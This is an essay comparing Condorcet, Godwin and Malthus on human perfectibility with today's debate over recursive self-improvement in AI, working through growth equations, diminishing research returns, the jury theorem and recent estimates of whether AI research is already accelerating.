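# What the Enlightenment Debate on Human Perfectibility Teaches about Limits on Recursive Self-Improvement in AI

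## The two debates and how to compare them

In eighteenth-century philosophy, perfectibility is the capacity of human beings to keep improving. In the 1790s, the French mathematician Condorcet and the English philosopher William Godwin argued that knowledge and conduct, and perhaps human nature itself, could keep improving with no limit that anyone could state. Thomas Robert Malthus, an English clergyman, replied that people must eat and will keep having children, and that these two facts rule out the society Condorcet and Godwin hoped for. A similar dispute is now under way about artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems have begun to help build better ones, and researchers disagree about whether this process will speed up enormously or stall.

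In both debates, one side describes a process that builds on its own results, and the other names something the process needs or cannot change and predicts that it will stop there. Because the Enlightenment debate took place more than two hundred years ago, we can now check what became of each objection.

### The debate of the 1790s

The word entered the argument in 1755 through the Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who was no optimist about it. In his *Discourse on the Origin of Inequality Among Men*, Rousseau asked what separates people from animals and settled on a "faculty of self-improvement" that gradually develops all the other faculties, in the species as well as in the individual. An animal is after a few months what it will be all its life, and its species is after a thousand years what it was in the first. (The English phrase is G. D. H. Cole's translation, so its echo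 of today's "recursive self-improvement" is an accident.)

Rousseau thought this faculty "almost unlimited", but he did not assume it would make people better off. People can lose what they have acquired, and old age or accident can leave a person worse off than an animal that still has its instincts. He feared that the faculty was the source of all human misfortunes, since it produced errors and vices along with discoveries. He also saw that improvement depends on communication, because among people scattered through the woods, a discovery would die with whoever made it. Condorcet and Godwin used the word "perfectibility" for the same gradual accumulation but were far more hopeful about where it led.

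Godwin (1756–1836) trained as a minister outside the Church of England but moved away from his early beliefs. He was earning his living as a writer in London in 1791, when he persuaded a publisher to support him while he wrote a survey of recent political philosophy. The survey grew beyond its original plan and was published in February 1793 as *An Enquiry Concerning Political Justice*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000) describes it as an immediate success and as the founding work of philosophical anarchism, the view that government corrupts people and that they will need it less as their understanding grows.

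Godwin argued that people act on what they believe, so vice and weakness rest on error. He thought sound reasoning, adequately communicated, always defeats error in the end, so human beings can keep getting better for as long as they keep learning. The first edition of his *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* already had a chapter on human inventions as "Capable of Perpetual Improvement". He rewrote the book heavily for a second edition in November 1795 and a third in December 1797, and the revised text contains the clearest definition of the disputed word. "Perfectible" there means able to be made continually better. Godwin added that this is opposed to reaching perfection, because a perfect being could not improve any further.

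Godwin expected improvement to have no last step because every mind starts in ignorance, takes in impressions, stores them in memory and combines them, so the stock of impressions must grow as long as people perceive and remember. He was more careful about the conditions than his reputation suggests. He allowed that the structure of the body puts some things permanently out of reach, and that truth can lose for a long time, citing religious controversies that had left scarcely a trace fifty years later. He also held that truth would spread only if no comet swept away the species and no new Attila brought back barbarism.

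Condorcet (1743–1794) came to the subject from mathematics and government. He was perpetual secretary of the French Academy of Sciences, a pioneer in the theory of voting, and an increasingly central politician in the first years of the Revolution. He largely drafted a constitution that the Jacobins, the radical party, set aside for their own. When he attacked theirs, the national Convention ordered his arrest. The *Editors' Introduction* to a modern English collection of his writings describes what followed. He hid for some nine months in Madame Vernet's house in Paris, where he wrote the *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* with scarcely any books. Fearing for his hostess, he slipped away dressed as a peasant. The authorities arrested him, and the next day he was dead in his cell, aged fifty. The *Sketch* appeared in 1795. He had called it a "prospectus" for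 a much larger work, which helps explain why so much of it reads as assertion.

The *Sketch* divides history into nine past epochs and a tenth still to come. In the chapter on the tenth, Condorcet set out three hopes: an end to inequality between nations, growing equality within each nation, and the real improvement of human beings. From the past course of science and society he concluded that "nature has fixed no limits to our hopes" and that human perfectibility is indefinite. By "indefinite" he meant that we can state no limit to progress, either because there is none or because we do not know where it lies. He thought this conclusion held even if people's natural faculties stayed the same, and he offered the improvement of those faculties as a further, less certain hope.

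Condorcet qualified these claims too. He asked for no more confidence in his forecasts than past observations could support. He thought that inequality would shrink but not disappear, and that upheavals in the physical world could cut progress short. On the length of life, the subject on which readers have most often taken him for a fantasist, he wrote, "Certainly man will not become immortal". Godwin, by contrast, looked forward to a time when the power of mind over matter would let people control illness and ageing and become immortal, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

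Malthus published his reply anonymously in 1798. The full title of *An Essay on the Principle of Population* refers to the speculations of Godwin and Condorcet, and several chapters answer them point by point. In the preface, Malthus traced the work to a conversation with "a friend" about one of Godwin's essays. Biographers identify the friend as his father, Daniel. The discussion had widened into the general question of whether society could improve, and Malthus wrote the essay to state his side more clearly than he could in conversation.

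Malthus took two things as given: that people need food, and that sexual desire is necessary and will stay nearly as it is. He then argued that population can always grow faster than the food supply, so something must constantly hold it down, and that will be misery or, very probably, vice. He concluded that no society can exist in which everyone lives in ease and leisure, without anxiety about feeding a family. He called the difficulty insurmountable, but he claimed less than people often attribute to him. He accepted that human beings had made great progress from the savage state, and thought this was among his opponents' best arguments. He credited David Hume, Adam Smith and Robert Wallace with stating parts of his main idea before him. He also wrote that he would gladly retract if someone could remove the difficulty, even in theory.

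Nobody in this quarrel predicted that human beings would reach perfection, though the vocabulary can suggest otherwise. Keith Michael Baker, who retranslated Condorcet's tenth epoch for the 2004 *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind*, found that "perfectibility" suggests absolute perfection more strongly in current English than it did in eighteenth-century French, and mostly chose words such as "betterment" instead. Malthus sometimes described the other side's hope as progress "towards perfection". Even a sound argument that perfection is impossible does not refute the claim that improvement can continue.

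The exchange was also lopsided. Condorcet died four years before the *Essay* came out, so he could not answer it. Godwin answered it briefly in 1801 and at length in 1820, by which time his fame had collapsed.

### The debate about AI

The AI debate grew out of an argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which the British statistician I. J. Good published in the yearbook *Advances in Computers* in 1965. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces the idea to a 1959 piece by Good, written before he had named it, and finds a looser version in Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to surpass human powers soon after they got started. *Nicolas de Condorcet and the First Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis* (Prasad, 2019) goes back much further and credits Condorcet with having the idea first.

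Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Many retellings leave out that proviso, but the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge includes it when he quotes the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

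The weak point in Good's argument is between the last two steps. His premises support a chain of machines, each better than the one before, but they do not determine how much better each machine is or how long it takes to arrive. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale, the second scores 150, and every later gain is half the previous one. The next scores are 175, 187.5 and 193.75, and they keep rising without ever reaching 200. If the gains grow instead, or each machine arrives in half the time its predecessor took, the same chain can produce an explosion. Most of the current disagreement is about which of these cases is closer to the truth.

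A feedback loop is a process whose output later becomes one of its inputs, as when interest left in a bank account earns more interest. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the feedback loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. An intelligence explosion is a very fast rise in AI capability driven by RSI. RSI can happen without an intelligence explosion, just as savings can compound for decades without making the saver rich.

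*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an analysis of the mathematics of such loops, uses the term RSI for everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it. At the near end of this range, AI has already found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, a basic operation in training AI models, and has helped write the code for new AI systems. Further along, AI systems run experiments and act on the results. At the far end, they do all the research, and people neither design the next system nor check the steps. The definition includes systems that edit their own files, systems that build entirely new ones, and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. RSI in its weak form therefore already exists, but it is much harder to say how far along the range it can go and whether progress then accelerates.

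The AI debate differs from the older one in what people want to be true. Condorcet and Godwin hoped for unlimited improvement, and even Malthus, who thought he had found the limit, wrote that he ardently wished for the improvements. Many people who take an intelligence explosion seriously dread it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives several reasons why RSI might be extremely dangerous. For example, AI capabilities could advance faster than safety research, and larger jumps between models would leave society no chance to learn from the failures of intermediate ones. People with these fears may welcome the kind of obstacle that was bad news in 1798. Rousseau, who doubted whether the capacity to improve had done humans any good, is closer to the present mood than Condorcet or Godwin.

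### Four questions for an objection

To ask of an old objection only whether it was "right" runs several things together. Four narrower questions separate them:

1. Was the mechanism real?
2. Did it bind when and where its author said?
3. What relieved it, if anything did?
4. Did the conclusion against improvement follow from it?

Malthus's argument shows how much the answers can differ. People indisputably need food, but he also claimed that no equality and no reform of landholding could remove the pressure of population "even for a single century". That claim about timing could be false even though people need food. He concluded that no society can exist in which all live in ease, which is narrower than the claim that improvement must stop. Condorcet could have accepted Malthus's conclusion and still expected knowledge to grow. The same test applies to supporters of improvement. Good predicted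 the wrong date for the ultraintelligent machine, but we can infer little from that error about whether his mechanism is real.

How a constraint eased matters most for the comparison with AI. If a constraint on human societies eased because people changed their behaviour or found a substitute for what was scarce, the matching constraint on AI will ease only if something can play the same part. The timing of a limit also matters, because a ceiling on AI capability that binds next year calls for very different preparations from one that binds after a millionfold improvement.

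Even clear answers would carry limited weight. The debate of the 1790s is a single case, and people compare it with the AI debate because the two look alike, so the resemblances are easy to find and the differences easy to overlook. Those differences are large. The human minds Godwin wrote about each start in ignorance and must learn everything afresh, while engineers can copy a trained AI system in full. Human generations take decades, while AI companies replace their models within months. A historical parallel can show that a certain kind of argument has failed before, and why, but not how likely it is to fail again.

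Hindsight also distorts the comparison, because it makes the losing side look foolish and hides the reasons that persuaded intelligent people at the time. It is fairer to judge each writer by what he could have known when he wrote. Malthus complained in 1798 that neither side gave the other a hearing. Defenders of the existing order treated the reformers as knaves or madmen, and the reformers treated their opponents as slaves of prejudice or as men defending their own profits. Opinions formed in that climate changed quickly. When Godwin travelled in the Midlands in 1794, he met with curiosity and kindness everywhere. Six years later he wrote that he had fallen into "one common grave with the cause and love of liberty". Malthus's *Essay* had come out in between, but there had also been years of war with revolutionary France, and much of the public had turned against Godwin's politics before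 it weighed his arguments.

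## Whether discovery speeds itself up or runs out

### Condorcet's loop

In *Future Progress of Man*, the 1796 English text of the tenth epoch, Condorcet used a feedback loop to explain why progress would continue without a known limit. He argued that advances in science improve the art of teaching, and better teaching in turn speeds up science. He thought this "reciprocal influence" grew constantly stronger, and he counted it among the most powerful causes of human improvement.

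Condorcet's evidence came from mathematics. He wrote that a young man leaving school in the 1790s might know more mathematical principles than Newton had learned or discovered. Mathematicians had found ways to prove more truths in less space, so a student no cleverer than Newton could learn more in the same number of years. Condorcet expected this to happen in every science and every generation.

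The loop also works by increasing the number of people who do science. Condorcet estimated that even in the most enlightened countries, scarcely "one in fifty" of those born with talent receives the instruction needed to develop it. Schooling for everyone, women included, would therefore greatly enlarge the pool of researchers. He thought more researchers would help most in sciences that need many observations over a wide territory, such as botany and the study of the weather, but would also help where discoveries come from solitary thought, because people without genius can still make small improvements.

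Taken literally, the figure of one in fifty also limits how far the number of trained minds can grow. Educating every talented person would multiply that number fiftyfold, which is between five and six doublings. After that, it could rise only if the population grew or talent became more common. Improvement in teaching has no such obvious limit, but it depends on people continuing to find quicker ways to teach a growing body of knowledge, and Condorcet knew of an objection to the idea that they could.

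### Whether the mind fills up

He reported a worry that progress would eventually stop, however much remained to be discovered, because people can know only part of what there is to know, and the number and complexity of the things they already knew would come to absorb all their powers. He noted that nobody expected the truths themselves to run out, since the relations of magnitude alone form a system too large for the human mind ever to grasp in full.

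Condorcet replied that knowledge can be compressed. As facts multiply, people learn to classify them, bring them under more general facts, and express complicated relations more simply, so the same mind can take in more of them with the same attention. Ordinary students can eventually follow results that at first only the most concentrated thinkers could. He proposed two aids to this process. The first was "technical methods", meaning tables and similar arrangements that show at a glance how many objects are connected. The second was a universal language of signs, modelled on algebra, that students would learn together with the science it described. He observed that a better method makes the mind both more powerful and faster, unlike in mechanics, where a gain in force reduces speed.

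This is a good answer to the objection as Condorcet stated it. Algebraic notation does let schoolchildren solve problems that once defeated scholars. But Condorcet also granted that unsolved questions might one day demand more effort than the learned could give, and he answered that simpler and more general methods "would soon come to their aid". His reason was that whatever creates the need for new resources also produces the means of supplying them, but he gave no argument that the supply would keep pace with the need. Each new discovery can take more work than the last even if truths remain plentiful and minds have room for them. Economists call this diminishing returns to research, and the old objection still stands in this form.

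### Better instruments, then better minds

Tables, notation and schools give the same minds better tools. Condorcet also hoped that the minds themselves might improve, but he argued for this mainly by analogy. Breeders had changed domestic animals, and parents seemed to pass on their features and physique, so he thought they might also pass on whatever bodily structure intellect depends on. He suggested that education might even improve that structure.

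AI research has a similar pair of stages. An AI system can be a tool for human researchers whose own abilities stay the same, or it can design its successor, so that the research improves the mind doing it. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion concerns the later stage.

The parallel is imperfect because changing the mind is the easy part for AI. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, draws its main distinction between bounded self-refinement and open-ended RSI. In bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed outside standard, such as a set of software tests. In open-ended RSI, the system also changes the standard or the mechanism of improvement. A model that trains on its own checked answers changes its internal organisation, which Condorcet would have placed in his later stage, but this still counts as bounded because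 the standard is fixed. Nearly all the surveyed papers are about the bounded kind.

The difficult step for AI is therefore to judge, without outside help, whether a change was an improvement. Chen and colleagues found that self-improvement works best when a formal proof checker or something equally strict judges the changes, and worst when the model assesses itself. They cite an influential result that language models without external feedback largely failed to correct their own reasoning and sometimes made it worse. Condorcet took his best example from mathematics, where a reader can check a proof. AI models have also learned most successfully from their own output in mathematics and coding, so neither his example nor their success is a safe guide to fields where errors are harder to detect.

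### The jury theorem as an explosion

Prasad credits Condorcet with a mathematical model of an intelligence explosion as well as a loop, and finds the model in a theorem from Condorcet's 1785 book on probability and majority decisions. Suppose a group must decide whether a statement is true or false. Each member has the same probability p of being right, with p greater than one half, and members err independently and report their views honestly. The majority is then more likely to be right than the minority, and the probability that it is right approaches 1 as the group grows.

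If p = 0.6, each voter does only slightly better than a coin toss. In a group of 11, the majority is right when at least six members are right. The probability that exactly k members are right is the number of ways to choose k people from 11, multiplied by 0.6^k and 0.4^(11 − k). Adding these probabilities for k = 6 to k = 11 gives the majority a 0.753 probability of being right. For 101 voters, the same calculation gives 0.979.

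Prasad sees a virtuous cycle here. More accurate groups design better instruction, which raises p, and better medicine, which raises the number of voters. Both make the next round of decisions more accurate. Prasad calls the curve's limit of 1 "Condorcet's singularity".

The name is misleading, because this curve flattens out. Going from 11 voters to 101 adds more than 22 percentage points of accuracy, but adding any number of voters after that can gain only about two more. The virtuous cycle would bring the group to that ceiling sooner without raising it. An intelligence explosion needs a quantity that can keep growing by large factors, and the probability of answering a given question correctly cannot exceed 100%. The theorem also applies only to statements that someone has already put to the vote. A million voters could settle whether a proposed proof is correct, but someone would still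 have to think of the next one.

The theorem holds only under certain conditions, which Condorcet took seriously. Prasad notes that Condorcet wanted the public to vote by post instead of in large meetings, where factions could form and people would stop judging for themselves. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a larger group is less likely to be right, and the majority of 101 such voters is right about 2% of the time.

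Independence matters most for AI. A company can run thousands of copies of one model, so voters are easy to add, but copies with the same training may make the same mistakes. If they always err together, a majority vote of 101 copies that are each 60% accurate is no more accurate than one copy. Suppose instead that they err together on half of all questions and independently on the rest, with each copy still 60% accurate on both halves. The majority is then right 60% of the time on the shared half and nearly 100% on the other, so its overall accuracy cannot exceed 80%, however many copies vote. Developers can make the copies differ, for instance by giving them different information, but how far this restores independence has to be measured. Condorcet has a better claim to have anticipated the AI debate with his loop between science and teaching, which has no built-in ceiling of this kind.

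### What two centuries of research cost

Condorcet was right that knowledge would keep growing. In computing, for example, the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many (Thorstad 2024, *Against the singularity hypothesis*). But Thorstad also collects evidence that such progress now takes far more resources than it used to.

The best-known figure comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues. They studied Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the amount of research needed for the same improvement in chips rose eighteenfold, which means that research productivity halved roughly every ten years. Chips kept improving at the old pace only because the industry put in vastly more labour and capital.

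Other fields show the same pattern. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs approved for sale in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields slowed by 15%. Thorstad argues that this happened because earlier generations had already found the most promising drugs and farming techniques and left the more complicated ones, not because researchers were lazy or badly trained.

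Part of the trouble is that as knowledge in a field grows, newcomers have more to learn before they can add to it. Condorcet thought he had answered this problem, which the economist Benjamin Jones described in 2009 as a "burden of knowledge". Researchers respond by studying for longer, specialising more narrowly and working in larger teams. Compressing knowledge to make it easier to learn still works, as any school mathematics course shows, but it has not kept up with the growth of knowledge at the edge of a field.

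The objection that discovery runs out therefore rests on a real mechanism, but one that slowed research without stopping it. Research kept advancing largely because of the other half of Condorcet's loop, the growing number of researchers. Societies trained far more of them than his had and gave them far more money. This growth has a limit when the researchers are people, because no country can increase their share of its population forever. If AI systems can do research, and each advance makes them cheaper to run, the supply of researchers no longer depends on births and schools.

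### An equation for both outcomes

A single equation can describe discovery that speeds up and discovery that fades. Let A stand for how good a technology is. The standard form in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* is:

rate of improvement = k × A^r

Here k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent r determines how much the present level of the technology helps or hinders the next improvement. The table shows what happens for three values of r if A takes one year to double for the first time.

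| r | Speed of improvement after A doubles | Time taken by the tenth doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as fast | About 23 years | Growth continues but fades |
| 1 | 2 times as fast | 1 year | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times as fast | About 16 days | Growth keeps accelerating |

When r is below 1, A still rises but each doubling takes longer than the one before, whereas when r is above 1, each doubling takes less time. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this second case self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising even when outside inputs, such as human researchers and chips, stay fixed. In the equation, A then reaches infinity at a finite date, but real feedback loops take time to complete and would depart from the equation before that date.

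To see what sets r, it helps to separate the effects that Condorcet's argument ran together. The economist Charles Jones did this in 1995 with a model in which the rate of improvement depends on the number of researchers, L, as well as on A:

rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

The constant δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 to allow for people working at the same time who duplicate some of each other's effort. The number β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. The exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find. Growth therefore fades if the number of researchers stays fixed, which is the modern form of the objection to Condorcet.

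Automation changes the result because the researchers become part of the technology. Suppose AI systems can do AI research as well as people can, and let A measure how efficiently they use computing power. With a fixed stock of computers, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers they can run. L now grows in proportion to A, so we add its exponent λ to the exponent on A, and r becomes 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β.

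For example, let λ be 0.75 and β be 0.5. With a fixed human workforce, r is 0.5 and progress fades. With automated researchers, r is 1.25 and progress accelerates. Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in both cases. After ten doublings of efficiency, each further proportional gain takes 32 times as much research. But in the automated case there are 1,024 times as many researchers. After accounting for wasted effort, they accomplish about 181 times as much, so progress is between five and six times as fast as at the start. If β were 1, difficulty would grow faster than research output, and progress would slow despite the enormous workforce.

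The model assumes that research needs only researchers, although AI research also needs computing power for experiments. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that the model describes a growing number of equally able workers, so "labour explosion" is a more accurate name for the result than "intelligence explosion". If the AI systems also became more intelligent, progress could be faster than the model implies.

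### Harder problems against more researchers

Thorstad doubts that automated researchers would escape diminishing returns. He compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. The easy fish near the surface are caught first, and those that remain are deeper and warier. He accepts that AI systems could ease Benjamin Jones's burden of knowledge, since they may well be better than people at mastering a large stock of it. But they would still face a shortage of easy discoveries, because that shortage doesn't depend on who does the research. He adds that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

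Thorstad also disputes the evidence for an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers defended the idea by arguing that increases in intelligence always bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was Alan Turing, whose modest advantage in intelligence over an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when nobody had used up the easy ideas, and that it gives no reason to expect the same return after many rounds of improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer, so the example does not show that intelligence made the difference.

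Some of Thorstad's evidence depends on the choice of scale. He cites a review in which exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in tasks such as chess, Go and weather prediction. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that chess ratings are logarithms of playing strength, so when a program's rating rises linearly, its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. Neither measure is more correct, so we cannot tell from the chess results whether intelligence itself shows diminishing returns. The figures for drugs and chips do not have this particular weakness, because they compare research effort with countable results.

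The main reply to the argument from diminishing returns accepts that returns diminish. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that fully automating AI research could lead to a "software intelligence explosion", a period of rapid progress from better algorithms and data alone. Cunningham and colleagues list Eth and Davidson's work among the studies whose historical estimates show that AI software progress would not accelerate without additional feedback loops. Automation supplies such a loop. Thorstad is right that a small decline in productivity compounds, but growth in the number of researchers also compounds, and his argument does not compare the two. He defines research productivity by what a fixed amount of research achieves, while in this scenario the amount of research grows.

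Measurements have not settled which effect is stronger. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated the return to software research in computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, which trains AI by trial and error. They use r differently, for the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles. This equals λ divided by β in the notation above, so the dividing line is again 1. Much of the probability in their estimates lies above 1, but the ranges are wide and include values below it. They warn that the available measures of research input and output are very poor.

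Forecasts of the size of an explosion are therefore uncertain too. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) guess that in less than one year, it has about a 60% chance of producing more than three years of AI progress at recent rates, and about a 20% chance of producing more than ten. So even proponents of the idea think the larger outcome is unlikely, and three years of progress in one is far from unlimited growth.

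Thorstad's distinction between a single moment and a long process still matters because λ and β need not stay the same. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training much more than others, and they think this could produce "growth spurts" that die away. Suppose training requires two processes that use equal computing power. If AI reduces the computing power needed for one to almost nothing but cannot improve the other, training becomes nearly twice as efficient and then stops improving. Some components also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can only double in efficiency. These gains resemble the fiftyfold increase in Condorcet's pool of educated talent, which would be large but could happen only once.

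### How strong is the loop now?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI had already reached self-sustaining acceleration. Their test multiplies three quantities. If the product is above 1, each improvement in AI leads to a larger proportional improvement in the next round, and progress accelerates without outside help.

They first calculate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Algorithmic efficiency means how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of capability. They use an estimate that it triples every year and assume that research inputs do too, so the return is 1.

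They then need to know how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI test results into one scale. In the past, models trained with about 2.7 times as much compute scored roughly 6.5 points higher. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as an equal increase in compute.

The remaining quantity is how much each extra index point adds to research effort. Almost no direct evidence exists, so the paper calculates how large it would have to be. With a return of 1 and a rise of 6.5 points, the product reaches 1 when each point adds 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. Suppose new algorithms make training 2.7 times as efficient and raise the index by 6.5 points. If each point adds about 15% to research effort, the increases compound to roughly the same factor of 2.7, which is just enough to produce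 another improvement of the same size. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had made its research 15% more productive.

The paper compares this threshold with the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its first coding agent. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold. At 15% per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

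The paper calls this a rough calculation, and several of its inputs are weak. The fourfold gain is the engineers' own estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. It comes from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points belong to Opus 4.8. It also describes people's work on their own tasks, and research requires more than labour. A broader survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over 16 points would be only about 4% per point. All of these problems suggest that the true figure is lower than 9%.

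The threshold is just as uncertain, and the estimate could be too high or too low. Published estimates of yearly progress in algorithms differ widely. One is two and a half times for the first phase of training the largest models, and another is ten times for the whole training process. If nothing else changes, the lower figure raises the threshold to about 18% and the higher one lowers it to about 7%, in which case the 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Research inputs may also be growing faster than the threshold calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Faster growth in inputs would mean a lower return to research and so a higher threshold.

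The effect of an extra index point on research effort can also be estimated without surveys. The paper shows that, if companies spend their research budgets efficiently, this effect equals the share of the budget spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by a number for how much capability counts compared with quantity. An older study implies that this number is between 0.15 and 0.3, so companies would have to spend between half and all of their research budgets on running AI systems to reach the threshold. The paper has no data on the actual share but suggests that it is still small compared with spending on staff and experiments. A small share would agree with the paper's conclusion that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, although the study behind that conclusion dates from 2023.

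Cunningham and colleagues expect the 9% figure to change. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because AI was of little use to researchers at that earlier stage. The 9% is an average over 16 points, so the latest points may have added more. If the gain per point had risen in a straight line from zero and the fourfold total were correct, the last point would have added about 17%, which is above their threshold. If the total gain were only twofold, the last point would have added about 9%. Existing surveys cannot distinguish between these cases, so Cunningham and colleagues want randomised trials that measure how much research productivity rises when people work with more capable models.

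## Food against population

Malthus's main objection was that each gain in food would bring more people to eat it. He could have granted Condorcet every advance in science and still denied that most people would ever live in comfort.

### Two ratios and two checks

Malthus's argument required two assumptions, that people must eat and that sexual desire will stay nearly as it is. Nobody disputed the first. Godwin had conjectured that desire might one day fade, and Malthus answered that it seemed as strong in his own time as two or four thousand years earlier. He acknowledged individual exceptions, but they did not appear to be increasing.

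Malthus then compared two rates of growth. Population, if nothing holds it back, grows in a geometrical ratio, multiplying by the same factor in every period (1, 2, 4, 8). Food grows at best in an arithmetical ratio, gaining the same amount in every period (1, 2, 3, 4). Geometrical growth always overtakes arithmetical growth eventually, and the gap then keeps widening. But people cannot live without food, so the actual population can never run far ahead of the supply. Malthus concluded that something must be holding population down all the time, and he called anything that does so a check.

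Malthus used Britain as his example, assuming it had seven million people and just enough food for them. He assumed the population would double every 25 years. He supposed that the harvest, with the best possible farming policy, might also double in the first 25 years. In each later period it would grow by the same amount, enough to feed another seven million people.

| Years from the start | Population without checks (millions) | People the food could support (millions) | People without food (millions) |
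|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 25 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 50 | 28 | 21 | 7 |
| 75 | 56 | 28 | 28 |
| 100 | 112 | 35 | 77 |

Malthus argued that the 77 million people in the last row would never be born or would die early, so Britain's population would not reach 112 million. He repeated the calculation for the whole earth to rule out emigration as an escape. Starting from a billion people, he found that after 225 years the ratio of population to food would be 512 to 10.

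The preventive check operates when people put off marrying because they foresee that they could not support a family. Malthus found it in every class in England. An educated man with a small income feared that marriage would push him down among the tradesmen. A labourer on eighteen pence a day hesitated to divide it among four or five people. Servants in wealthy houses were reluctant to give up their comfortable places for marriage and a "miserable alehouse". The positive check shortens lives, and it fell mainly on the poor. Malthus pointed to the many deaths among poor children in towns, and to farm boys so stunted that at eighteen they looked fourteen or fifteen. He also listed war, disease, great cities and unhealthy trades as checks. He classed every check as either misery or vice, including late marriage, which he thought almost always led to vice. He softened that judgement in the edition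 of 1803.

Together the checks form a feedback loop in which population growth undoes gains in living standards. Suppose a country has enough food for seven million people, and its population grows to seven and a half or eight million. Food prices rise, and wages fall because there are more labourers than jobs. Poor people then delay marriage, and the population stops growing. Meanwhile, cheap labour encourages farmers to plough new land and improve the old until there is enough food again. As life becomes tolerable, people marry earlier, and the cycle restarts. Malthus admitted that few people had noticed this oscillation, which he blamed on historians writing almost entirely about the upper classes.

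### What he knew about each ratio

Malthus supported the geometrical ratio with figures from North America, where land was cheap and people married young. New England had 21,200 settlers in 1643 and half a million people in 1760, although he believed that more people had left the region than had joined it in between. Its population had therefore doubled about every 26 years. Farming districts in the interior had doubled in 15 years, and the crowded coast in 35. In a footnote, which the facsimile edition *First Essay on Population* reproduces, he explained that he took the numbers from Richard Price, who was quoting a pamphlet by Ezra Stiles that Malthus did not have at hand. They were still a fair guide. The population of the United States rose from 3.9 million in 1790 to 63 million in 1890, four doublings in a century, though millions of immigrants contributed.

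Malthus also had evidence that populations recover quickly when food is plentiful. An epidemic in Prussia and Lithuania killed nearly 250,000 people in 1709 and 1710. Over the next five years, there were 180 births for every 100 burials, compared with about 150 in the other periods for which he had records.

Malthus had no measurements for the arithmetical ratio. He thought that doubling Britain's harvest in 25 years was the most anyone could ask, and that quadrupling it in 50 was contrary to everything people knew about land. He therefore chose equal additions as an upper limit, which he considered "certainly far beyond the truth".

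The American figures seem to contradict this limit, since food there had kept up with a population that doubled every generation. Malthus replied in another footnote by comparing fertile, empty country to a large reservoir fed by a moderate stream. A growing population can draw more water every year, but it also empties the reservoir sooner. Once farmers have occupied all the good land, they can raise output only by improving it, and he expected the gains from improvement to shrink. Thorstad makes the same point about research with his fishing pond.

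Malthus's argument could hold even if his famous claim that food grows only arithmetically is wrong. An unchecked population that doubles every 25 years grows by about 2.8% a year, or sixteenfold in a century. Food that grew by 2% a year would also grow geometrically, but only sevenfold in the same time. His argument fails only if food keeps growing faster than 2.8% a year, or if people stop responding to more food by having more children.

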